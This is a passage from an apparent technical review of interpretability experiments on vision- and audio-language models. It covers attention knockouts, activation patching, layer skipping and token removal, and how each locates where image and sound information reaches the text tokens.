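The knockout curves also can't show whether blocking the video would correct the model when the picture causes a wrong answer about a sound, because they include only examples the model answered correctly. The late masking test did include wrong answers, but it used ordinary videos, in which the picture and sound usually match.

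The measures can disagree too. A knockout might make "siren" less likely without changing the answer letter, or it might leave "siren" in place and remove an invented dog bark. Because the judge penalises invented sounds, the 50% improvement may partly reflect fewer mistakes rather than more correct sounds. Selvakumar and colleagues describe the improved scores as approaching those for ordinary clips. If the improvement is relative to the 23% that they reported for mismatched clips, it would reach only about 35%, compared with 60% for ordinary clips. (The earlier scores may come from a different prompt, so this comparison is rough.)

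### Whether attention sinks explain the late effect

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent late integration in captioning may come from attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content. The first token of a text is a common example.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found sinks among the image tokens of LLaVA and other models, mostly in the background of the picture. These tokens have extremely large values in a few fixed positions of their vectors. Kang and colleagues identified them with

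φ(x) = max |x[d]| / RMS(x), over the sink dimensions d

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of all the numbers in the vector, which measures their typical size. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink dimensions are 1415 and 2533, the same two as in the text model it was built on.

When Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to these sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. Despite their high attention weights, the sinks also added much less to the text tokens' vectors than other image tokens did.

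Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the same kind of token in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The last token's attention to video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high, but was concentrated on a few tokens, usually the first in a frame. These tokens had unusually large vectors, with peaks in the same dimensions as a sink in the system instructions. They weren't yet sinks at layer 30. Together with the unchanged accuracy, this convincingly explains the late attention to video in multiple-choice questions.

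Attention sinks don't explain the captioning results. If the generated words attended only to sinks in the late layers, blocking the video should have had as little effect as in Kang and colleagues' test, but it lowered the scores for visual descriptions by about 40%.

The knockout is also unlikely to have caused the effect by damaging the model's general ability to write, because that would have made both the visual and the sound descriptions worse. Blocking the audio left the visual descriptions intact, and blocking the video improved the sound descriptions. Increased attention to the remaining tokens probably isn't enough to explain the effect either, because blocking video and audio for all text tokens didn't hurt performance on the multiple-choice test.

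The timing also fits poorly. In Selvakumar and colleagues' experiments, attention from generated words to video rose to 20–40% over layers 15–30, before the video sinks appeared in Suharitdamrong and colleagues' measurements. The tasks differ, so sinks could appear earlier during captioning, but neither study shows this.

Attention weights overstate the importance of sinks, but they can also understate a token's importance. Audio tokens received 40–50% of the attention from generated words in layers 0–5 and almost none afterwards, yet blocking audio in the final layers lowered the scores for sound descriptions by up to half. A few attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer's attention module, may still use audio at a few important words, and average attention would not show this.

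Suharitdamrong and colleagues allow for this possibility, writing that captioning and question answering "may engage distinct routing at late layers", and they list open-ended generation as a limitation of their study. Different routes explain the evidence better than sinks do. The contrast between transcription and audio questions in *Direct or Mediated?* supports this explanation, since transcription also depends on generated words attending directly to the recording.

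Cascone and colleagues provide more direct evidence from captions. They swapped the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips and examined the words that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B used for each event. Words for the event in the soundtrack received an average contribution of 5.90 from audio positions and 0.00 from video positions. Words for the event in the picture received 8.32 from video and 0.19 from audio. So the model draws directly on both inputs as it writes a caption. But these figures are totals over all layers, so they don't show how much of the transfer happens in the late layers.

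### An experiment that would decide

To settle the dispute, researchers could give Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the same mismatched clips in both tasks. For a street scene with the sound of a siren, they could ask the model to describe the sound and, separately, to identify it from four options that include "siren". In both tasks they would block access from a chosen layer to the top, once for the question tokens and once for the generated words. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a similar design for images, with separate knockouts for the question, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the generated answer.

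The key comparison would block the sinks and the other video tokens separately. If sinks cause the late effect, blocking them alone from layer 31 onward should change the descriptions as much as blocking all the video tokens. If visual content is still passing into the generated words in those layers, blocking the sinks should have little effect, and blocking the other video tokens should cause most of the change. Blocking equal numbers of random tokens would show how much change to expect from a knockout of that size.

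Descriptions and multiple-choice answers also have to be measured the same way. Researchers could fix the text of a description up to the word "siren" and record that word's probability, as they do for an answer letter. They would also need to count correct and invented sounds separately in descriptions the model writes freely, because fixing the text can hide how an early mistake affects later words.

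A knockout of only layers 31–35 during captioning would be the most informative single experiment. If the descriptions stayed the same, the two studies would largely agree, and the late damage would come from slightly earlier layers that the nine-layer windows also covered. If the descriptions changed, the final layers would matter for captions but not for multiple-choice answers.

### Where content moves and where it forms

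Even a knockout that identified the exact layer would only show where information moves between tokens, which can happen long after that information has formed. Suppose the image tokens already represent "dog" when they enter the language model, and this information reaches the question tokens at layer 10. Blocking attention between them at layer 10 lowers the probability of "dog", although that layer only copied the information.

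The content can also form after the transfer. The question tokens might collect information about fur, ears and a snout at layer 10, and a feed-forward module might combine these into "dog" at layer 14. That module works on one position at a time, so that step has no connection between tokens to block. The knockout curve would again drop at layer 10, with no distinct change at layer 14.

These two cases could produce identical curves. The drop near layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5-13B is therefore compatible with the encoder recognising the dog, the language model recognising it in later layers, or the two sharing the work. Separating relevant patches from the rest shows which part of the picture the information came from, but not whether it arrived as a recognised object or as a set of features.

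A flat curve has a similar limit because blocking the image doesn't remove visual information that the question tokens have already copied, as *ModaLens* points out for reports. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B no longer needed access to the video from layer 31 onward, but its question tokens could still hold information from it. Layers 31–35 could continue processing that information, so skipping them might make an answer wrong even if blocking attention to the video doesn't.

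## Copying activations between runs

Attention knockouts show where information moves, but not whether a position already holds the information needed for the answer. Activation patching can test this by copying activations from a run with one input into a run with another. If the answer changes to fit the first input, the copied activations held enough information to change it.

### A patch worked in numbers

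*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for text models, and the same procedure works for sound and images. Suppose a recording contains a barking dog and the prompt ends with "The animal in the recording is". The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the barking and gives "dog" a probability of 0.80. The researcher saves the activations.
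2. In the corrupted run, silence of the same length replaces the barking, and the probability falls to 0.10.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the silence again, but at layer 20 the researcher overwrites the text tokens' vectors with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual, and the probability rises to 0.66.

The recovery score is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

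recovery = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

The score here is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8. If the same patch at layer 5 raised the probability only to 0.17, the score there would be 0.1. Repeating the patch at every layer gives a curve of score against layer.

Plotting probabilities can make that curve look more abrupt than the underlying change. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises its probability from 1% to only 7%, but from 30% to 76%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to use the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers.

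### Restoring a signal and removing it

The patch above restores a signal, which tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to bring back the answer in that setting. Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This removes the signal and tests whether the model needs it at that site. The two tests can disagree when an answer depends on two sites:

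| Arrangement | Restoring one site | Removing one site |
|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough | Answer returns | Answer survives |
| Both sites are needed | Answer doesn't return | Answer is lost |

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, ran both tests on seven models. They degraded photographs with blur, noise or low light, and kept the cases where a model was right about the original and wrong about the degraded version. Then they restored all the image tokens, one layer at a time. They defined the repair limit as the first layer where restoring the tokens fixed fewer than half as many answers as restoring them at the input.

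They also point out that removing the image signal from the clean run at a given layer is exactly equivalent to restoring the text tokens in the degraded run at that layer. The sequence consists of a prefix, the image tokens and the text after them, including the last token. Both interventions leave degraded image tokens and clean text tokens, so the rest of the computation is identical. "The image tokens are no longer needed at layer 12" and "the text tokens are sufficient at layer 12" are therefore the same finding, and reporting both adds no evidence.

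Copying the text tokens' activations usually began to restore the answer some layers before copying the image tokens' activations stopped restoring it. In the layers between, copying either group was enough, so a removal test alone would have made both look unnecessary.

The repair limit varied by model but hardly by type of damage. On one benchmark, the estimates for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.44 layers. The task mattered more in Gemma 4 12B, which has no image encoder and whose limit was about four layers later on one benchmark than on another. In the five models that Bhutani and colleagues tested with probes and the logit lens, both methods could still extract information from the image tokens at layers where restoring those tokens no longer helped.

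### What the corrupted run changes

A patch can trace only what differs between the two runs. If meowing replaces the barking, the patch traces which animal the model hears. If silence replaces it, the patch also traces whether there is any sound at all. (Some studies copy in an average over many inputs instead, as *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) does.)

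Early work on images shows how much this choice matters. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted patching to BLIP, an older image model, and found the largest effects in later layers. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) found the largest effects in very early layers. In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward modules in layers 1–4 had strong effects, whereas in a text model with the same base, those in layers 4–7 did.

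Basu and colleagues first tried adding random noise to the image tokens and to the words referring to the image, but with 576 image tokens affected, they had difficulty restoring the answer. So they kept the image the same and changed the question. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "Which city is this building located in?" with a question about the Taj Mahal. Since both runs contained the same image, the experiment can't show where the image tokens acquire their content. The early layers they found may be where the model handles the phrase "this building", or looks up facts about it.

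*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) returns to adding noise to the image tokens. It adds enough to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time.

### Image tokens, question tokens or the last token

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images that give different answers to the same question, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B. When the task was naming an object, copying the image tokens' activations from the other run switched the answer even in deep layers, while copying the question tokens' activations had no effect at any layer. When the task was locating one object relative to another, copying the image tokens' activations switched the answer only in the earlier layers, and copying the question tokens' activations switched it in the middle layers.

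The effect of the question tokens on object naming depended on the set-up. It was substantial when the prompt listed the possible answers. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and copied in the question tokens' activations from the original run at every layer, the model named the object correctly for 100% of synthetic images and 82% of natural ones. The question tokens had contained information about the object, but the model followed the image tokens when the two conflicted.

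Salazar and colleagues conclude that the last token normally reads the object directly from the image tokens, and that the question tokens serve as a fallback. Such a fallback would explain why accuracy barely changed in their knockouts when they blocked the last token's access to the image. It also gives reason to doubt that similar knockouts in LLaVA revealed the usual route. However, neither their patches nor their knockouts included the markers that the chat format adds around the question. The object's identity might reach the last token through those markers, which would explain both results without a fallback.

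Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, compared ordinary images with recoloured ones, such as a blue banana. In nine models, they copied activations from the ordinary run into the recoloured run. They used the logit lens to choose layers, based on where the prediction at the last token began to favour the colour in the picture. Copying the last token's activations changed the answer, for example from "blue" to "yellow", in at most 1% of cases. Copying those of the image tokens changed it in 51–84% of cases, and copying those of the text tokens changed it in at most 2%.

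They also copied every token at once, which changed 60–84% of answers. That figure is not evidence about the layer, because replacing the whole sequence makes the rest of the computation identical to the ordinary run. The differences between token groups are more informative. At these depths the last token already favoured "blue", but overwriting it did little, presumably because later layers could read the colour from the image tokens again. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) did find effects at the last token after copying the outputs of its attention modules, from layer 10 to 21 in Qwen3.5-4B.

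### Three patterns in audio models

In March 2026, Chen, Huang and Lee applied the recovery score to five models in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*. Their recordings and prompts were like those in *AudioLens* and covered the same four attributes. They replaced each recording with silence, then restored the activations of all the text tokens at one layer. They kept only examples that a model answered correctly with the sound and incorrectly without it.

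- In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15 for most attributes.
- In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero for most of the stack and rose sharply in the final third, at around layers 18–31.
- In Voxtral, it reached its maximum earlier than in the other models, most clearly for emotion and gender.

Every such curve must start at zero, because the text tokens are the same in both runs at the input and copying them changes nothing. It must end at one, because copying the text tokens at the final layer also replaces the last token, which restores the answer completely. Only the rise between these points can vary, and it shows at which layer the text tokens have collected enough information to determine the answer.

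The results don't establish Chen, Huang and Lee's further conclusion that the Qwen models process sound and text independently for most of their depth. After a patch at layer 10, the text tokens keep attending to silent audio tokens in every later layer, which may override partial information about the sound. The patches also didn't change the audio tokens, so a Qwen model could recognise a dog at those tokens by layer 5 and still produce a curve that rises late. The sharpness of the rise is uncertain too, because the score uses probabilities.

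The differences between models are more convincing, because the method and recordings were the same for each model. In DeSTA2, recovery also levelled off well before the critical layers that *AudioLens* reports, which is further evidence that the text tokens can determine the answer before it becomes the likely next word.

When single tokens were patched, recovery was highest at the last token, which Chen, Huang and Lee call a bottleneck. Some of this is unavoidable, because recovery at the last token must reach one by the final layer. More interesting is a smaller effect at the words listing the possible answers, which appeared in the middle layers of the Qwen models for animals, and in DeSTA and Voxtral for languages. These words may collect matching information from the sound.

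Other audio experiments also found effects at the last token in late layers. When Peng and Nuchged copied that token's activations between recordings in a Qwen model, the answer shifted at layer 26 but hardly at layer 1. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) used 100 pairs of questions about different events in the same recording, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni. In the early to middle layers, copying activations at the words that named the event shifted the model's estimate of when the event began. Copying them at the last token shifted the estimate only in the final layers. The choice of layer may therefore explain much of the contrast with the blue bananas, where the patches were made in earlier layers.

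### Why an early patch can't locate the middle layers

Answers could be read from Qwen3-Omni's audio tokens with the logit lens, and Fan and colleagues used patching to test whether the model uses the sound's content at those tokens. They took ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the sound but incorrectly when they set the audio features to zero. They then copied the audio tokens' activations from the run with sound into the run without it, across a whole band of layers.

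| Band patched at the audio tokens | Clips restored | Logit gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early (below layer 17) | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle (layers 17–38) | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late (above layer 38) | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

Audio tokens can't attend to the question, so once they are clean at one layer, they stay clean at every later layer. An early patch therefore gives the middle and late layers clean audio too, and it would succeed no matter which layers used the sound. Because the patch recreates almost the whole clean run, the score of 10 out of 10 mainly shows that the method works.

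The three patches differ in the layer at which clean audio first becomes available. Starting at layer 17 is early enough for nearly all of these clips, and starting after layer 38 is too late. Most of the audio information the text tokens need must therefore reach them before the late band. That transfer could happen near layer 18 or near layer 38, and the information could have formed much earlier, even in the audio encoder.

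Fan and colleagues also patched the text tokens in the middle band, which restored 9 of 10 clips. By the end of that band, the text tokens held enough to produce the answer while the audio tokens still carried no sound, which fits the failure of the late audio patch. Success in the middle band is therefore not specific to the audio tokens, where the logit lens had found the answers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their test localises only coarsely and doesn't single out the middle layers. With only ten clips, a result of 9 out of 10 is also compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%.

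### Early image states in late layers

In November 2026, *Process then Retrieve* used patching within a single run to ask how much image tokens change with depth. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the researchers overwrote the image tokens at layers 15–17 with their own vectors from layers 2–4. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical. The average was 0.20 for image tokens, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text tokens. Two other models showed the same contrast:

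| Model | Image tokens overwritten | Text tokens overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

The paper concludes that image representations undergo little or no transformation across the layers. But the effect would also be small if the model no longer used the image tokens in the late layers, since any replacement would then be harmless, however different it was. Copying the early image states into the middle layers of PaliGemma-3B, where the tokens probably still matter, produced a larger divergence of 0.89. Copying in late image tokens from an unrelated photograph would distinguish the two explanations. If that also left the output unchanged, the original result would not be evidence that early and late states are similar.

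The large effect for text is nearly guaranteed because the text tokens include the last token, and overwriting it in the final layers discards almost everything the model has computed about the next word. Another result in the paper complicates its claim that text needs the full depth of the network. In PaliGemma2-10B, replacing the text states in the final layers with those from layers 18–22 lowered the correct answer's logit by only 0.21.

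The experiments used at most 100–200 images and a single counting question. They support the narrower conclusion that these models hardly depend on late changes to the image tokens when answering that question.

### Different circuits for pictures and words

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found evidence that changes to the image tokens do matter. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks with matching image and text versions, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The models were usually more accurate on the text versions.

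For each task and form, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, since testing millions of them one by one would take too long. They then replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with those from a different prompt, and added the highest-ranked components to the circuit until it preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

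The picture and text circuits shared only about 18% of their components on average, after a correction for chance. Overlap was close to zero at the picture or word list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token. The picture circuits were about twice as large as the text circuits, which limited how high the overlap could be.

Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged components between the circuits for the text and picture tasks. Exchanging the components at the question or at the last token barely reduced performance, so different components can do similar work at those positions. Exchanging the components that processed the picture and the word list reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. The two forms of a task differ mainly in how the model processes the picture or word list before using it to answer the question.

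### Moving late image activations back

As the image tokens passed through the layers, they became more similar to the tokens of the matching text. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happened too late, after information from the image had moved to the question tokens. To test this, they ran each picture prompt once and saved the image tokens' activations from a later layer. They then ran the prompt again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer. For example, in Gemma-3-12B's counting task, moving activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

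This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. It also added 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions about photographs from a standard benchmark.

Back-patching gives the image tokens extra processing, which alone might improve accuracy. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks, and the gains were smaller than those for pictures in about 79% of comparisons. Repeating the procedure on the same picture usually lowered accuracy, so more processing alone isn't enough. However, they chose the best of many combinations of layers for each model and task, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for recalling facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for judging the mood of a scene in Pixtral.

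These results make it hard to defend the idea that visual input becomes meaningful at a single layer. The image tokens can reach their most useful form after information from an earlier version has already passed to the question tokens, so the layer with the clearest visual content may contribute little to the answer. The earlier version must still be meaningful enough to support the many correct answers that models give without back-patching. Meaning develops at different layers in the image and question tokens, and accuracy depends partly on how useful the image tokens are by the layers where the question tokens receive information from them.

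## Skipping layers and removing image or audio tokens

Patching gives a model activations it would otherwise lack, while an ablation takes computation away. How much it takes away depends on the design.

*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports two ablations at layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 1. The full model scored 61.95% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Skipping image processing only at layer 20 lowered the score to 61.66%, while discarding the image tokens from layer 20 onward lowered it to 59.13%. The larger drop can't be attributed to layer 20 alone, because discarding the tokens also removed the image from the 12 layers above it.

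### What an ablation takes away

Researchers first choose the layers, which may be a single layer, a sliding window, or a range that grows from the bottom or the top of the stack. They also choose the tokens, either all of them or only those of one modality, and what happens to them:

- Layer skipping passes each vector on unchanged, so h(i, l) = h(i, l−1).
- Mean replacement adds an average update instead of the token's own, so h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + ā(l) + f̄(l). The bars mark averages over the tokens of many inputs.
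- Token removal deletes the positions at some layer, and they stay deleted in every later layer.

An image token that skips a layer still has a vector that text tokens could attend to. Palacios and colleagues block this attention in the layers they skip, so their version of layer skipping includes an attention knockout.

The table shows what remains after six interventions in a model with layers 0–31.

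| Intervention | Layers that still process the image tokens | Layers where text can still collect image content |
|---|---|---|
| Block text from attending to the image in layers 0–5 | 0–31 | 6–31 |
| Skip image tokens in layers 0–5 and block access to them | 6–31 | 6–31 |
| Remove image tokens from layer 6 onward | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Skip image tokens in layer 20 and block access to them | All except 20 | All except 20 |
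| Replace image-token outputs with averages in layers 20–31 | 0–19 | 0–19 |
| Skip layer 0 for all tokens | 1–31 | 1–31, but text also loses layer 0 |

If the image tokens are removed from layer 6 onward, the model can use the image only in layers 0–5. Skipping layers 0–5 does nearly the opposite, because the image is then available only in later layers. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the question tokens collect that information in layers 8–14. Skipping layers 0–5 may then have little effect on the model's answer, while removing the image tokens at layer 6 prevents the information from reaching the question tokens.

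### Skipping layers for image tokens only

Palacios and colleagues skipped image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B, and averaged the results over six benchmarks with 2,000 questions from each. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is the full model's score and 0 is its score with the image removed from every layer. For example, LLaVA scores 61.9% on GQA with images and 39.1% without them, so a value of 0.9 would mean about 59.6%. This scale is stricter than comparing accuracies directly because it measures how much of the image's benefit remains.

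One test skipped only the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on. All three models' scores stayed above 0.9 with the first six layers skipped. Scores fell to roughly their level without an image only when about half the layers were skipped.

They then skipped windows of five layers at a time. This did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA (25% depth), layer 16 in OneVision (44%) and layer 12 in InternVL2 (38%). Skipping windows at the very bottom or top made no difference.

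In each model, that location is about four layers before the peak of label overlap, where the last token's vectors group most clearly by what the picture shows. This order makes sense if visual information takes a few layers to pass through the question's tokens and reach the last token. Windows of five layers are too wide to measure the delay precisely, but the same gap in three models is unlikely to be a coincidence.

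### What the paired knockouts add

This kind of skipping includes a knockout and also removes the updates to the image tokens, so either could cause the damage. Palacios and colleagues therefore ran the knockout alone over the same layers, leaving the updates in place. Any extra damage from skipping must come from the missing updates.

In OneVision, the two curves separated between layers 6 and 12, where extending the knockout did no harm but extending the skipped range did a lot of harm. The text tokens didn't yet depend on the image in these layers, but the image tokens had to be processed there to be useful later. This is good evidence that OneVision's language model does its own processing of an image before the text tokens use it.

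In LLaVA, the curves fell together. Blocking access to the image tokens did as much damage as blocking access and also skipping the updates to those tokens. Palacios and colleagues conclude that LLaVA processes the image and passes it to the text in the same layers. But the result would look the same if the updates hardly mattered, so this comparison is not evidence that they helped.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues found something similar by stopping LLaVA's image tokens from attending to one another in layers 1–7. With the text already blocked from collecting most image content in those layers, this change lowered the GQA score only from 61.51% to 60.78%. The feed-forward modules still processed each image token separately, so the experiment tested only the exchange of information between image tokens. The researchers suggest that these layers mainly convert the encoder's features into a form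 the language model can use.

### Why text depends on the early layers

Palacios and colleagues also skipped layers on six text-only benchmarks. Removing just a few layers from the bottom brought performance close to guessing. Skipping four consecutive layers did little harm only when those layers were in the second half of the stack.

They suggest that the early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases. For example, a tokenizer may split "skateboarding" into several pieces, which the model has to combine before it can use the word. Image tokens have already been through an encoder and don't need this step. This fits with *LatentLens*, which found that image tokens entering the language model most resemble word vectors from later layers.

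The comparison isn't completely even, though, because skipping a layer for a textual input affects every position, including the last token, while the last token still goes through the layer when it is skipped only for image tokens. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the last token's special role. Skipping early layers only for the words before the last token would show how much.

### Deleting one layer at a time in an audio model

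Fan and colleagues skipped single layers in Qwen3-Omni for all tokens, including text, and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Skipping layer 0 lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while skipping an interior layer never lowered it by more than 10. Not counting layer 0, the average loss was within one point of zero in each of the early, middle and late bands. They conclude that the model takes in the sound at layer 0 and that the answer doesn't depend on any one interior layer, because the rest of the network compensates for the missing one.

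Forty clips can support only a coarse version of that conclusion. Each clip counts for 2.5 points, so a 10-point loss means a net loss of four correct answers. If removing a layer ruined one answer in 20 on average, all 40 answers would still be unaffected about 13% of the time. Individual answers are also noisy because this model sends each token through only a few of its many expert modules, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones.

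The averages are steadier because they pool many layers, but they could hide one important layer among several unimportant ones. The experiment rules out an interior layer that matters as much as layer 0, but not one with a 5-point effect.

It also doesn't show that layer 0 matters mainly for sound. The deletion removed that layer from the processing of the question as well, and the text results suggest that this alone could do severe damage.

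To separate these effects, Fan and colleagues examined a clip about the Kennedy assassination. The word "assassination" stopped appearing at the audio tokens only when they deleted layer 0 or layer 1. Audio tokens can't attend to the question, so damage to the model's processing of the question can't explain this loss. This result is better evidence that the first layers process the sound, but it comes from one clip.

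In the same clip, deleting layer 47, the last layer, prevented a valid answer, but the answer still appeared inside the model whichever single layer was deleted. Fan and colleagues infer that the last layer delivers the answer. Over the 40 clips, however, deleting a late layer lowered the score by only about one point on average. If removing layer 47 regularly broke the output, the average drop would probably be much larger.

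### A first layer that needs image tokens but not the image

LLaVA's first layer matters more than the layers just after it, even when researchers block only its access to the image. When Fan, Zhao and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to any image token in layer 1, the average score over four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA fell from 72.6 to 65.2. Doing the same in layers 2–7 lowered it only to 72.1.

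They suspected that the text tokens needed somewhere to direct their attention. To test this, they added up the attention that a text token gave to the image and assigned the total to one randomly chosen image token. This method, which they call attention merging, keeps the balance of attention between text and image but withholds 575 of the 576 patches.

| Intervention in LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA score |
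|---|---|
| None | 61.95% |
| Access to the image blocked in layers 1–2 | 57.41% |
| Attention merged into one image token in layers 1–2 | 61.98% |
| Access blocked in layers 9–15 | 51.73% |
| Attention merged into one image token in layers 9–15 | 49.42% |

In the first two layers, merging removed the damage completely, and it hardly mattered which token received the attention. The encoder may have given that token some information about the whole scene, but the text tokens didn't depend on details from different parts of the image. Image tokens seem to act as attention sinks at this depth.

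Merging didn't help in layers 9–15, so the damage in those layers comes from losing content. Blocking the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention lowered the score to 54.09%, while blocking the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93%.

This probably explains part of the early drop that Zhang and colleagues found in their LLaVA knockouts and attributed to general information about the scene. Every window with that drop included the first layer.

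### Switching off the extra layers in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B allows a simpler test because its text tokens collect visual information only in the extra cross-attention layers. Switching off one of these layers removes one chance to collect that information, without leaving any image token partly processed.

Palacios and colleagues kept the extra layers in a chosen range and switched off the rest. They report each result as a percentage of the full model's score.

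| Extra layers kept | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between layers 10 and 65 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 103.5% |
| Outside that range | 34.0% | 45.0% | 39.5% |
| Between layers 15 and 65 | 104.1% | 94.3% | 99.8% |

A score of 39.5% may suggest that the outer layers supply a fair amount of visual information. But zero on this scale means no correct answers, and a model can answer some questions without looking. InternVL2-8B, given no image, keeps about 39% of its score on the same multiple-choice benchmarks and 51% on the same open-ended ones. The outer layers of Llama do no better than that, so on their own they probably contribute almost nothing. (The two models may differ in how well they guess.)

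The overall gain to 103.5% comes from the multiple-choice benchmarks; scores on open-ended questions fell slightly. The middle layers are therefore enough for most of these questions, although the outer layers may still help a little when the model has to produce its own answer.

### Removing image and audio tokens from some layer onward

Xin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-Modal LLMs*, deleted all the video tokens, all the audio tokens, or both at a given layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniVinci-9B and Qwen3-Omni-30B. Performance collapsed when they deleted the tokens at a layer in the first half of the model. It recovered rapidly as they moved the deletion from 50% to 80% of the way through the model, and deleting the tokens later than that made almost no difference.

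The test showed the same pattern on three benchmarks, with videos ranging from under a minute to an hour. The transfer to the text tokens happened at similar depths, even though an hour of video contains far more information than a short clip. This suggests that the depth depends more on the model than on the length of the recording.

Xin and colleagues conclude that the early layers rely heavily on video and audio tokens, but their experiment instead supports the claim that the text tokens haven't collected enough information by the time of an early deletion. Deleting the video and audio tokens at layer 3 also removes them from layer 15, and the loss at layer 15 may be what ruins the answer.

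The borders at 50% and 80% are approximate. Xin and colleagues' method for speeding up models gradually removes tokens, then deletes the rest at about 80% depth. Moving the final deletion two layers earlier or later changed the average score by at most 0.21 points.

The upper border for Qwen3-Omni agrees with the patching results. Xin and colleagues delete the remaining tokens at layer 39 of 48, and Fan and colleagues found that restoring the audio tokens above layer 38 rescued none of their ten clips. Both methods therefore suggest that the audio tokens contribute little beyond that depth.

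#### Different tokens can go at different layers

Suharitdamrong and colleagues used their knockout results to choose a separate removal point for each group of tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. For videos with sound, they deleted the video and audio tokens after layer 26 of 36 and the question tokens after layer 29, but kept the answer options. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of six tasks, and the time to process the input fell from 2.29 to 2.09 seconds.

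They also tested prompts with several separate items, such as four pictures and a recording that matches one of them. They removed the four pictures' tokens after layer 25 but kept the recording's tokens, which came later in the prompt, until layer 31. Their knockouts had shown that information moved from the pictures to the recording's tokens, and from there to the last token. Accuracy didn't fall on any of six such tests, though each had only about 100 questions.

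The point at which a token is no longer needed therefore depends on its position in the prompt as well as its modality. An audio token near the end can also hold information about images, which is lost if the token is deleted.

#### Layer 26 reverses the order

Fan, Zhao and colleagues found that discarding the image tokens from layer 26 onward lowered LLaVA's GQA score less than skipping the image only at that layer (61.91% versus 61.40%). They suggest that the text has already absorbed the visual information by then, and that image tokens add noise in later layers.

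Another possible explanation is that skipped tokens reach layer 27 without their usual update, so the text tokens may attend to slightly wrong vectors. Discarding the tokens avoids this problem. Both effects are small, and the larger drop is about 65 questions out of roughly 12,000. These results support removing the tokens at layer 26 much more strongly than they support either explanation of what the tokens would have done there.

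#### Removing the image while the model writes

The deletions so far happened while the model processed its input. Fan, Zhao and colleagues also tried waiting until LLaVA was writing its answer before removing image information. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens so that each new word can attend to them, and the researchers deleted the image's entries from this store at chosen layers.

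| Layers without image entries | GQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.2 |
| 1–8 | 61.8 | 33.8 |
| 9–15 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| 26–32 | 61.9 | 31.1 |
| 1–32 | 61.7 | 26.1 |

GQA scores barely changed even with every entry deleted. Its answers are single words or short phrases, and the model chooses the first token before the deletion takes effect. MM-Vet requires longer answers, and its score fell by about five points. Most of the drop came from questions that involve reading text in the image, where the score fell from 23.9 to 13.5.

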